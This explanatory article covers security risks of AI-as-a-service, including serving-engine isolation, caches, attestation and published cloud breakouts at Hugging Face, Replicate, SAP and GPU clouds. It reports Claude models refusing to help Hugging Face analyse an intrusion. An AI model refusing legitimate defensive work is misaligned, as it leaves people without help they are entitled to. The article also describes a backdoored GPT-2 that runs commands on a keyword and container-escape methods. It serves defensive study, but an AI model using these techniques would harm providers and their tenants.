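# Security risks of AI as a service: tenant isolation, privacy of inference data, rate limits and vendor lock-in

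## What customers share when a provider hosts the model

AI as a service is the sale of access to machine-learning models that run on the seller's own computers. An insurer, for instance, can send each claim over the internet to the provider (the company that runs the model) and receive a summary a few seconds later, without buying processors or installing a model. The provider serves many customers from the same machines, which is a large part of why the service is cheap. A customer that shares these systems with others is called a tenant. Tenants depend on the provider's software to keep their texts separate, and on the provider itself for nearly everything else, including keeping what they send confidential and having enough capacity when demand is high.

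### Four kinds of service

The best-known kind of AI service is an API to a closed model. An API, or application programming interface, is a web address to which a customer's program sends requests in a fixed format. A model is closed when its developer keeps secret its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Anthropic sells its Claude models this way. Its documentation page *Rate limits* also covers access through Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS, so a customer may reach the model through a company other than its developer.

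Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so many companies can sell API access to the same model. CoreWeave (2026), a company that mainly rents out GPUs, the processors on which most large models run, published a chart of eleven companies selling access to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their output speeds ranged from 22 to 205 tokens a second. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. The chart marks three of the eleven companies as running the model at reduced numerical precision, so providers selling a model under the same name may not be running the same computation.

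Other customers upload the weights of their own model, and often code, for the provider to run. The provider then holds a secret that belongs to the customer. Running customers' code on its machines also gives a hostile customer many more ways to attack than a text box does.

Customers who rent a GPU cluster share the least. They install their own software and decide who may use it. They may have the processors to themselves but still share the network, the storage and the provider's management software with other customers. API customers share the most, so this section follows an API request.

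### The path of a request

Customers need a key to send requests to a hosted model. *Powering the agents*, by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, includes an example request to Workers AI, the model-hosting service of the network company Cloudflare, with the customer's account number in the web address and a secret key in the message header. Anyone who has the key can send requests, which are billed to the account's owner. Encryption protects the message as it crosses the internet, but the provider ordinarily decrypts it on arrival because the model computes on the plain text.

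Red Hat (2026) describes the next part of a request's path in llm-d, an open-source system for directing requests to models, when it runs on Amazon's cloud. A load balancer receives the request and passes it to a gateway, software that forwards customers' requests to the machines running the models. (Resellers also operate gateways, sometimes in front of several providers.) The gateway holds the request while a scheduler picks one of several copies of the model, scoring each copy by its queue and by how much of the prompt's beginning it already has in memory. Every model service in the cluster attaches its routes to this one gateway, so an overload there affects all of them.

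Providers also limit each customer's rate of use. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model, and applies these limits to a whole organization. It uses a token bucket, in which each request draws from an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. A customer who has used up the allowance gets an error. Each customer's usage is counted separately, but customers share the machines that process their requests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Workers AI customers who pay per token compete with other people's traffic and have no strict guarantee that a request will go through.

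The request then reaches a serving engine, the program that loads a model and answers requests. Two common ones are vLLM and SGLang. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how a request is processed. The engine turns the text into token numbers, gives the request an identifier and puts it in a waiting queue, which is first come, first served unless the operator has set priorities. Before each round of computation, the engine selects which requests to run together, starting with those already producing output and then adding new ones as memory allows.

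A model answers a prompt in two stages, which *RAPID-Serve* (Masood, Gaur and Jayasena, 2026) distinguishes by what limits their speed. Prefill processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. Because the prompt's tokens are all known in advance, the processor can work on them in parallel, and the limit is its arithmetic speed. Decode produces the remaining tokens one by one, each depending on the last, and is limited by how fast data can move out of memory. Cloudflare runs the two stages on separate servers, according to *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov), so the intermediate results of each request also cross a network that all customers use.

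During this computation the engine joins the tokens of different customers' requests into what Gordic calls one long "super sequence". Position numbers and masks, which block the model from relating one request's tokens to another's, keep the texts from influencing each other. This separation exists only in the calculations, and neither the hardware nor the operating system isolates requests in the same batch from each other.

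The engine converts the output tokens back into text, and the gateway sends the text to the customer. The provider keeps records of the request. In Red Hat's test, the reply included the counts a provider needs for billing, 31 prompt tokens and 10 output tokens, and the request's identifier appeared in the scheduler's log. Such logs and billing systems hold entries for all customers together. Whether they also hold the text depends on the provider's policy and contracts.

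### Why sharing lowers the cost

To produce one token, a conventional model has to read all its weights from memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that NVIDIA's H100 processor, when serving a single request, performs about one arithmetic operation for each byte of weights it reads. It could perform about 295 in the same time, so nearly all its arithmetic capacity is idle. Batching uses that capacity by running many requests through the model together, so that the engine reads the weights once for all of them. Current engines update the batch after every step, removing finished requests and adding new ones without waiting for the rest.

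Memory limits how large the batch can grow. For each token, the model computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, which it consults when it processes later tokens. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the engine stores them in processor memory, in the KV cache. The cache amounts to a working copy of the customer's conversation in numerical form, and each further token adds to it:

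bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for keys and values. Layers are the stages of the model, heads are parallel lookups within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key contains. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. It uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one stored set of keys and values, so its 64 query heads need only 8 key-value heads. The product is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, an eighth of what it would be without the grouping.

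At that rate, a conversation of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a full-length novel, takes 42 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the model's weights alone need 140. If a provider loads the model onto a server with eight H100s, about 500 gigabytes remain for conversations. That is enough for eleven of that length or some 190 of 8,000 tokens, ignoring other working memory.

Newer designs need less cache memory per token. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives 70,272 bytes per token for a model of the DeepSeek-V3 type, which stores keys and values in compressed form. *Minima-KV* (2026) gives 65,536 for Qwen3.6-27B, where only 16 of the 64 layers keep a growing cache. Both are about a fifth of the Llama figure, but longer conversations can easily cancel out the saving. Singh describes reasoning workloads that push single requests toward 100,000 tokens and even a million.

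Early engines wasted most of this memory because they reserved one continuous stretch per request, long enough for the longest possible answer. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found that only 20.4 to 38.2 percent of the reserved memory held actual token data. Their engine, vLLM, uses a method borrowed from operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. vLLM handled two to four times the traffic of earlier engines without slower answers.

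Paging is now standard, and it makes the block table a security boundary. Adjacent blocks may belong to different customers, and an error in the table could put one customer's text into another's answer. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes vLLM's default as a single pool of blocks with no quota per tenant, which lets one tenant slow the others by sending many long prompts at once. Operators can share capacity more fairly by managing requests before they reach the model server. For example, llm-d's router offers fair-share queues and overload protection.

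Many prompts begin identically, with the same instructions or the same earlier turns of a conversation. Prefix caching lets the engine reuse the keys and values it has already computed for that beginning. vLLM does this in blocks of 16 tokens. It computes a fingerprint for each full block from the block's tokens and the previous block's fingerprint, so a match means that everything up to that point is the same. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that reusing a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens cut a small model's time to first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds, a difference that another tenant can also measure. OpenAI turns prefix caching on by default and discounts reused tokens by up to 95 percent.

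The provider decides how widely the cache extends. When OpenAI announced the feature in 2024, it kept caches separate between organizations and cleared them within an hour of last use. Cloudflare shares its cache across all the servers in a cluster and extends it from processor memory to disk so that sessions stay available longer. Gordic explains that vLLM returns the blocks of a finished request to the free pool with their contents still usable, and discards each old entry only when it reassigns the block. A customer's conversation can therefore remain in numerical form after the answer is complete, even if nobody decided to store it.

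Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* shows what a provider gains by packing more requests together. In August 2026 the company compared storing the KV cache for Kimi K2.6 at the usual 16 bits per number with storing it at 8 bits, which halves the space. Both tests used the same NVIDIA H200 processors and measured total tokens per second across all requests.

| Requests at once | 16-bit cache | 8-bit cache |
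|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 125 |
| 32 | 1,558 | 1,489 |
| 64 | out of memory | 2,192 |

For any given number of simultaneous requests, the 8-bit cache is slightly slower. The whole gain comes from raising the limit from 32 requests to 64, which increased peak output by 41 percent and cut the cost per token by about 30 percent. The largest drop on Cloudflare's accuracy tests was one percentage point. Each customer's request runs more slowly when more requests run at once. A request running alone got 137 tokens a second, one among 32 got about 49, and one among 64 got about 34.

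The first column also shows roughly how much privacy would cost. A processor that serves one request at a time produces less than a tenth of the output it produces when serving 32 at once, so a small customer that wanted its own hardware would pay many times more per token. The increase would be much smaller for a large customer, which could fill the batch with its own requests.

### Containers, virtual machines and Kubernetes

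Outside the serving engine, providers separate programs with more general tools, such as containers. A container is a packaged program that the operating system keeps apart from others on the same machine. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and devices, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program in one container reach another.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, a smaller layer of software beneath it, divides the real machine among the virtual machines. This is a stronger boundary than a shared kernel, because an attacker who takes over the kernel in one virtual machine must still break through the hypervisor to reach another.

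Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across a cluster of machines. It starts them, restarts them after a crash and connects them to each other. It groups containers into pods; the scheduler in Red Hat's example is a pod of two containers. Kubernetes also keeps the permissions and secrets of the programs it runs, so an intruder who takes it over controls the cluster.

These boundaries matter most to customers who upload code or rent machines. They do little to protect API customers from one another, because the serving engine processes all their requests inside the same container.

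### Who might do harm

| Who | Position | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Sends requests to the same engine, or runs code on the same machine | Prompts, outputs, availability, and weights |
| An eavesdropper | Watches encrypted traffic on the network | Hints about prompts and outputs, from the size and timing of packets |
| A thief of keys | Sends requests in the victim's name | Money, the victim's rate limit, and any stored data the key opens |
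| The provider or its staff | Run the machines | Prompts, outputs, uploaded weights, and continued service |
| A court or government | Can give the provider orders | Stored prompts and outputs, and continued service |

What a hostile tenant can do depends on the kind of service. For an API, Addagada defines the hostile tenant as a legitimate customer who can send any request and time the answers to the millisecond, but who cannot read the processor's memory, send requests as somebody else or observe other customers' delays directly. A tenant who uploads code starts with an advantage because their program already runs inside the provider's systems.

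The developer of a closed model also has reason to distrust customers. To the developer, the weights are the most valuable thing on the machine, and any paying customer might be trying to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers.

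## Four answers to the risk: trust the provider, verify it, use several, or run the model yourself

Customers deal with these adversaries in roughly four ways. They can trust a provider that runs its systems well, require hardware-based proof of what software the provider is running, divide their work among several providers, or run the model on machines nobody else uses. Nearly everyone who argues for one of these approaches also sells it, and their documents make the case well but tend to leave buyers to work out the assumptions.

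### Trusting a well-run provider

The large providers take this view, and most business customers accept it when they sign up. An insurer with a handful of security staff cannot watch its servers all night, let alone examine the software that separates one virtual machine from another, but a provider can spread the cost of that work over all its customers. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a security team on call around the clock, outside firms that attack its systems to test them, and compliance with standards such as SOC 2 Type 2. Under that standard, an auditor reports on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. OpenAI also promises not to train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

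AWS has done security engineering that hardly any customer could attempt. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) presents the formal verification of AWS's hypervisor, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. AWS says that no employee, however privileged, can log in to the servers that host customers' virtual machines or read their memory. In conference slides, AWS (2026) adds that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and that the service terms make these limits on staff legally binding. The big clouds also promise to keep model developers away from customers' data. Microsoft says that neither OpenAI nor other customers can access the prompts sent to the OpenAI models it hosts, and AWS copies each developer's model into an account that the developer cannot enter.

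A large provider can also fix flaws quickly, by writing software that corrects thousands of machines automatically. CoreWeave's *The bar CISOs should set for AI infrastructure* says attackers now exploit a flaw within hours of its discovery, where it used to take days, so a company that installs fixes once a month is too late. CoreWeave advises buyers to ask any provider, including CoreWeave, whether hardware or only software separates tenants, how quickly it patches, and who is responsible for the safety of model weights. Buyers need to ask how duties are divided because providers accept only some of them. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* says AWS is responsible for the infrastructure, which outside auditors test, while the customer must judge how sensitive its data is and which laws apply.

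All this holds only if the provider is as competent as it says. Competence varies a great deal, which makes choosing a well-run provider much harder than it sounds. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reviewed 77 companies that rent out clusters of AI processors, most of them GPU clouds, which do little else. Only 19 earned a medal, and another 15 got a "participation ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. The ratings also weigh price, support and reliability, so a missing medal does not prove poor security.

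The terms also have to stay as they were when the customer signed, but the provider can change them. In June 2026, security analysts at Securosis wrote that regulated companies and European organizations had chosen Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, because it guaranteed that model developers would never see their data, and that AWS had now broken that deal. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* currently rules out sharing stored text with the developers. But AWS itself keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers.

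Contracts are weakest against the provider's own staff and against courts. An audit covers a past period, the customer's main recourse after a breach of contract is to sue, and neither an audit nor a contract can block a valid court order.

### Making the hardware prove it

Apple, Google, NVIDIA and the smaller company NEAR AI all build systems meant to replace the provider's word with evidence. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement of the service that runs its larger models, argues that outsiders generally cannot check a provider's promise not to log something, and that the provider itself often has no lasting way to enforce it. The argument is strong because its examples don't require anyone at the provider to be dishonest. An engineer tracing a fault might record thousands of requests at a load balancer. An administrator rescuing data from a failing server might also copy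 customers' prompts. Ransomware gangs target administrators' credentials because those accounts give wide access.

Apple therefore set five requirements. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request, then delete it. Technical limits must enforce this, so that nobody has to rely on policy. Staff must have no privileged access, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to single out one user without attacking the whole system. Finally, outside researchers must be able to confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use. They do this through attestation, a record signed by the hardware that shows which software is running. The user's device also checks this record before it sends anything.

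NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes three parties who distrust one another. The model's developer fears that whoever runs the machine will copy the weights. The customer fears that either of the others will read its data, and the machine's owner fears hostile code. NVIDIA's remedy is confidential computing, which runs the work in a hardware-protected area that the operator cannot read. NEAR AI (2026) criticizes the data processing agreements and retention pledges that others offer: "None of it binds the machine." According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the parties that cannot read a customer's prompts include Cohere's own staff, the cloud company and other tenants.

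NVIDIA says the technique "minimizes who must be trusted", but customers still have to trust others, including the chip's maker. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, point out that parts of NVIDIA's design are proprietary and undocumented, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine. Someone must also be able to check the attestation competently. VentureBeat reports a survey by the market researchers IDC and an industry group that promotes confidential computing, in which 84 percent of respondents cited difficulties with validating attestations and 75 percent cited a shortage of skills. NEAR AI concedes that in most deployments the operator checks its own evidence. It has brought in Intel as a separate verifier, although Intel also makes the processors whose protection is being verified.

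These promises have conditions. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a protocol that keeps prompts from the operator, but it assumes that the user runs or inspects the virtualization code, which few users will do. The system described in Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) checks its servers against reference values held inside Google. At launch it relied on an outside auditor, with more external inspection planned. Customers without the skills to check attestations can consult *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that re-checks providers' attestations every day, but then they are trusting the registry. A correct attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws, as NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges.

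Apple seems to accept much of this. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes the service's extension to Google's data centres and states that the service does not rely on confidential computing alone. For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, Apple requires attestation that traces back to at least two independent vendors. Apple also still pays for audits, the older kind of assurance. Ernst & Young's *Independent Service Auditor's Assurance Report* (2026) covers Apple's controls over setting up the servers. OpenAI is moving the other way. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the customer keeps the stored text, or at least the only keys to it. So trusting a provider and verifying it overlap more than the marketing on either side suggests.

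Verifying that a provider cannot read its users' prompts helps protect them from subpoenas as well as from staff and intruders. As the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out, a provider cannot hand over prompts it cannot read. The provider can still stop serving those users, however.

### Spreading the work over several providers

People who recommend using several providers worry most about dependence on one. A provider can raise its prices, lower its limits, retire a model or close an account, and attestation can't prevent any of that. AWS, for example, reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to any model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks AWS's terms or fails to answer questions about suspected abuse.

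The usual remedy is a gateway that lets the customer's application send requests to any provider in the same format. With the software described in LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, a developer selects a provider by changing a prefix in front of the model's name. Portkey sells a similar gateway that handles OpenAI's and Anthropic's request formats. The largest clouds now accept their rivals' formats too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026) promises that applications written for those two companies will run on Bedrock with few code changes. AWS presumably does this to attract customers, but customers who keep to a common format can also leave with few code changes.

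A provider can also let a customer down without meaning to punish it. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion in July 2026, Claude models refused to help with the analysis, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) relay this account in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, but note that Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models. They met similar refusals in their own security tests.

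The biggest AI companies already buy from many suppliers. Lambda, a GPU cloud, writes that it is rarely a frontier customer's only infrastructure provider. This is weak evidence for the argument about dependence, because processors are so scarce that these companies may be buying wherever they can.

Using several providers works only if they fail independently. Two resellers that pass requests to the same model in the same data centre will go down together. The substitute model also has to do the job well enough without weeks of rewriting prompts and repeating tests. Confidentiality gets worse, if anything, because each added provider is another company that may read the prompts, with its own subcontractors for the customer to check. The gateway also typically sees all of the traffic and holds a key to every account, and the customer may end up depending on it instead of on a single provider.

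### Sharing nothing

The case for dedicated machines is the simplest of all: what customers do not share cannot leak from one to another. A customer can buy its own hardware or rent whole servers. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) urges GPU clouds to give every paying customer separate machines. vCluster makes software that divides Kubernetes clusters among tenants, so it might have been expected to defend sharing. Its reasoning is that giving each tenant its own management software does nothing to stop a program that breaks out of its container from reaching a neighbour on the same server. (It also sells the software for running separate machines.)

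Frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced models, follow this advice when they are the tenants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent processors from GPU clouds. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt report that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters, which are whole servers without the provider's hypervisor. The labs also insist on zero trust, which requires every person and program to prove its identity even inside the network. They generally give the GPU cloud's operators read-only access, so staff can monitor the systems but not change them.

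Lambda describes similar motives among its largest customers. Some want predictable performance and control of the firmware, the software built into the hardware. Others process sensitive data and want no layer between themselves and the machine. Lambda offers them clusters that are physically separate from everyone else's, but it still controls two components in each server, one that handles networking and storage and another that monitors the hardware and starts it up. Renting bare metal therefore reduces the provider's power over the machine but doesn't eliminate it. NVIDIA now combines bare metal with attestation. In the arrangement its *Confidential AI Solutions* calls Confidential Bare-Metal, a lab operates and verifies the servers itself and does not have to trust the company that supplies them.

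The labs' behaviour slightly weakens the case for trusting the provider, since they ask customers to rely on shared systems and contracts but won't rely on either to protect their own model weights. That doesn't mean an insurer should do the same. A lab has enough work to keep a whole cluster busy, and it employs people who know how to secure a bare server.

Most customers have neither advantage. SiliconANGLE's *Multi-tenancy expands secure enterprise AI infrastructure* (2026) describes how providers sell idle capacity by the token. A customer who refuses to share hardware pays for that capacity instead. Cisco warns that customers who rent bare metal become responsible for securing the operating system, processor drivers, data and model weights. Microsoft, which rents out dedicated virtual machines for running models, also tells customers that they manage the infrastructure. A private server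 has no other tenants, but attackers can still reach it if its owner leaves it open to the internet.

Customers who run the model themselves can normally choose only open-weight models, but that restriction is loosening. Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's confidential computing to install closed models on customers' own premises while protecting the weights. The developer then needs proof that the customer's machine can be trusted. vCluster admits that even a single-tenant data centre with no outside connection keeps some risk, since somebody can bring in an infected USB stick.

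### Which adversary each answer addresses

| Adversary | Trust the provider | Verify the hardware | Use several providers | Use dedicated machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Depends on the provider's isolation | Helps if the neighbour takes over the host, less if it attacks the model's own software | No protection, and more places to fail | Removes the neighbour from the machine; rented clusters may share a network |
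| Eavesdropper | Only if the provider disguises size and timing | Little: encrypted packets still have a size and a time | Little | Strong if traffic stays inside the customer's network |
| Thief of keys | Limits and alerts reduce the damage | None | More keys to steal | The customer must guard its own |
| Provider or staff | Contracts and audits | Strong against reading, none against refusal of service | Strong against refusal of service, weak against reading | Strong on owned hardware, partial on rented |
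| Court or government | Weak: the provider must obey | Leaves less to hand over | Keeps work going if one provider must stop | The order has to reach the customer, or the owner of rented machines |

No column does much about a stolen key, because to every one of these systems the thief looks like the customer.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about priorities. A hospital may care most about secrecy, and a shop's chatbot about staying online. The rest turns on questions that evidence can answer:

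- How well do providers keep tenants apart when a competent attacker tries to cross over? If only the careless ones fail, a buyer can choose around them. If good ones fail too, dedicated machines look much better.
- How often does one customer's text reach another through an ordinary bug, with no attacker involved?
- What can a stranger learn from response times and packet sizes alone? Contracts forbid providers from reading prompts, but they do not hide a delay.
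- What do providers really store, for how long, and who has managed to obtain it?
- Can an ordinary customer check an attestation, and does the protection survive an attacker who has the server in their hands?
- Do rate limits protect honest customers from floods and stolen keys, or mainly protect the provider?
- How much work does it take to leave a provider, once a customer has built its prompts, tests and stored data around one model?
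- Do customers who run their own models make fewer mistakes than the providers they left? The whole case for self-hosting depends on this, and its advocates seldom offer figures.

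## Can customers' workloads be kept apart on shared machines?

Since 2024, security researchers with ordinary customer accounts have broken into the shared systems of Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP, DigitalOcean and several GPU clouds. Hugging Face also suffered a real intrusion in July 2026. The companies have since fixed the flaws described here. Most of the attacks began with code that the provider had agreed to run, and they spread because that code was poorly isolated from the systems all customers shared.

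### Why loading a model can run a customer's code

Many developers save their models as pickle files, the usual way to store objects in Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored object. Those instructions can call any function on the machine that opens the file, so whoever writes the file can run commands on that machine. The Python documentation includes a warning about this. A newer format, Safetensors, avoids the problem by storing the model's weights as numbers, without instructions.

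Hugging Face scans the pickle files that users upload and labels those it considers dangerous. When the security company Wiz tested the site, Hugging Face would still run a model it had labelled dangerous, because so many users depended on the pickle format.

Other services accept whole programs. Replicate, which hosts models uploaded by users, takes a container with the model, its software libraries and a small web server. SAP's AI service takes training jobs, which are programs. Even a dataset's settings file can carry code, because it may contain templates. A template is text with blanks for software to fill in, and some template languages can run commands while filling them.

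Scanning catches some hostile uploads, but a provider that hosts customers' models has to assume that hostile code will eventually run. The safety of its other customers then depends on what that code can access.

### Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP in 2024

Researchers from Wiz altered a copy of GPT-2, an early open-weight model from OpenAI, so that loading it ran their commands. They uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model and asked it a question through the website. Hugging Face's servers loaded the file, which gave the researchers control of the process. They then made a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command whenever a question contained a secret keyword.

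The researchers' code was running in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Each machine in Amazon's cloud can get its own credentials from an internal address, the metadata service. The pod could reach this address too, so the researchers obtained the machine's credentials and used them to log in to Kubernetes as the machine. Kubernetes gives machines more rights than it gives pods, and with these rights the researchers listed all the pods in the cluster and read secrets stored there. An attacker could have used those secrets to reach other customers' models. The researchers describe the open metadata service as a common misconfiguration or insecure default. A setting that stops pods from reaching the service closes this route.

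The researchers found a second weakness in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts users' applications. Running applications were well isolated, so the researchers ran their code earlier, while the platform was building the application from the user's instructions. The build machine was connected to an internal store of container images, the packaged files used to start containers. The store also served other customers and did not limit who could change what, so an attacker could have replaced other people's applications with altered copies.

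Replicate had secured its pods better. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers uploaded a container that ran their commands but had no Kubernetes account and no special rights over the machine. They noticed a network connection that their program had not opened. It belonged to a neighbouring container, which was connected to a database, and was visible because containers in the same pod share a network, which development teams often don't realize. The connection was unencrypted, so the researchers could read the traffic. They had no password for the database, but that container had already logged in, so they inserted their own commands into its connection.

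The database held the queue of customers' requests. Each entry contained the prompt, the name of the model, some details about the user, and a web address for progress updates. The researchers took an entry created by a second account of their own and replaced the address with that of their server. The server then received both the prompt and the answer, and they showed that it could also alter the answer. An attacker could have done this to anyone on the platform, including customers who sent prompts but had never uploaded a model.

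SAP AI Core trains and runs models on business data, and customers give it keys to their other cloud accounts to fetch that data. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes an attack that starts from a normal training job. SAP ran a proxy beside each job to filter its network traffic. SAP rejected jobs that asked for administrator rights but let a job run under any other user ID, including the proxy's. The filter exempted the proxy's traffic, so a job with that ID could reach the whole internal network.

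The researchers could access much of what they found there without a password. Six shared file stores held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer number. A logging system exposed the keys to its own storage. An old installation tool accepted commands from anyone who could connect to it, and the researchers used it to start a program with administrator rights over the cluster. They could then read the keys that customers had given SAP. They tested this on their own account and obtained its keys to Amazon storage, an SAP database and a store of container images.

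SAP fixed the first flaw after three weeks. Twelve days later the researchers reported two ways around the fix, and SAP finished its repairs in May 2024, 111 days after the first report. The researchers believe securing the internal services could have turned a complete takeover into a minor incident.

All three companies acknowledged the findings, so the attacks almost certainly worked. The findings are weaker evidence of how common such flaws are, because Wiz sells cloud security software and its reports cover the services where it succeeded. Hugging Face adopted that software after the test. Wiz reports that no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP.

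### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

A container can use a GPU only through the machine it runs on, called its host. Many providers rely on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to connect containers to GPUs, so a flaw in the toolkit affects many providers at once.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho of Wiz presented attacks using an earlier flaw in the toolkit, listed publicly as CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked that the folders it was about to connect lay inside the container, then connected them one by one. Connecting the first folder could change where the second led, after the check had passed. A specially made image could use this to give the container access to the host's entire file system.

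The two researchers tried the flaw at Replicate and found, in the host's files, the password to a central request queue. The earlier attack had gone through the network, and closing that route had left everybody's prompts in one database. At DigitalOcean, the host's files contained credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines, with customers' models, source code and secrets. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Wiz also found a way around the fix for this flaw.

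CVE-2025-23266 was even simpler to exploit, requiring an instruction file of only three lines. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs a helper program on the host, with full administrator rights, when it prepares a container. The helper took settings from the container's image, which the customer supplies. One such setting makes a program load extra code before it does anything else, so a customer could put hostile code in the image and use the setting to make the helper run it as the host's administrator.

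The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA received the report at a hacking contest in May 2025 and announced the fix on July 15. Version 1.17.8 keeps such settings from reaching the helper. The flaw's entry in MITRE's register of known flaws includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency that lists no exploitation. The agency entered it three days after NVIDIA's announcement, so it shows little about whether the flaw was exploited later.

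A year later, Nanos and colleagues still found the flaw at several GPU clouds. These providers ran containers inside virtual machines, so when the test program broke out of its container, it gained administrator rights only over the virtual machine. To reach the physical machine, an attacker would also have had to get past the hypervisor. If a virtual machine holds only one customer's containers, breaking out of a container doesn't expose anyone else's data. The researchers did not attack the hypervisor, so they did not measure how secure it was. They concluded that platforms relying on containers alone are much less secure.

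### What SemiAnalysis found at GPU clouds

That test was part of SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX 3.0 review. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. They looked only for known flaws and configuration mistakes, some of which had been public for over three years.

The worst case was a provider that put several tenants on one Kubernetes cluster. It used open-source software from vCluster to give each tenant its own set of management programs, known as a control plane, but all the tenants still shared an underlying control plane and the same machines. From their own account, the testers could see the names that other tenants had given to parts of their systems. They then found that the cluster's software was more than two years out of date and that its network rules failed to block traffic between tenants. The program that manages each machine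 was reachable from the public internet.

Each of these mistakes might have been harmless alone, but together they opened three possible routes into other tenants' systems. In an afternoon, the testers built a working attack that used one of these routes. They showed that it let them run commands on a second account, which the provider had set up for them.

Another tenant on the same cluster sold access to open-weight models, partly through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many model sellers. Its customers probably did not know whose machines processed their prompts, and any tenant on the cluster could have read those prompts. An attacker might also have changed the answers. This is especially dangerous for people whose AI agents run commands without asking, because an altered answer could contain a command that the agent runs on the user's own computer. The provider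 fixed the problems after several reminders over a few months, mainly by updating vCluster and following its recommendations.

Another provider separated its tenants only in what their monitoring dashboards displayed. Even there, the testers could see a machine belonging to someone else. After the provider fixed this, the testers found that the key their dashboard used to fetch data gave access to every tenant's logs and measurements. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place. The data covered processor use, project names, folder sizes, and the number and speed of requests to customers' models. It shows outsiders who the customers are and how busy their systems are, though it does not reveal their prompts.

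GPU clusters also have a second, very fast network for traffic between servers, and many use InfiniBand for it. InfiniBand separates customers by partition keys, which determine which devices can see each other. In a test that seems to date from November 2025, the testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers', because the provider had created a new partition for its customer but left the default one active. At another provider, the testers could see 80 machines on the network, while their own four could not reach each other. That provider said it had left out one of the protective keys in its rush to hand over the machines.

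Programmable network cards are a less familiar weak point. NVIDIA's BlueField cards are small computers with their own processor, memory and operating system, and providers use them to enforce the rules that keep tenants' traffic apart. By default the card trusts the administrator of the server it sits in, who in a GPU cloud is often the tenant. Testers checked a handful of providers and found at least one where a tenant could reach the card from the server. A hostile tenant might change the card's software, and reinstalling the server would not undo the change because the card has its own storage.

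Highly rated providers did better, though not perfectly. Microsoft's Azure passed the version checks for two important components in its Kubernetes service, but its NVIDIA driver was older than the required minimum. A low-rated provider failed all four checks in its comparison. An outdated driver does not by itself give one tenant access to another's data, so it should worry customers much less than the shared cluster.

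SemiAnalysis does not name most of the providers that failed or say how many had each problem, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from its article. The providers are not a random sample, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. A company that expects a review has a reason to fix problems first, but it may also hand over a half-finished cluster to meet the date. SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry and benefits from the attention alarming findings bring. Still, the testers confirmed many of the fixes themselves and got written confirmation of the rest, and the company whose software was involved in the worst case agrees with them about the facts.

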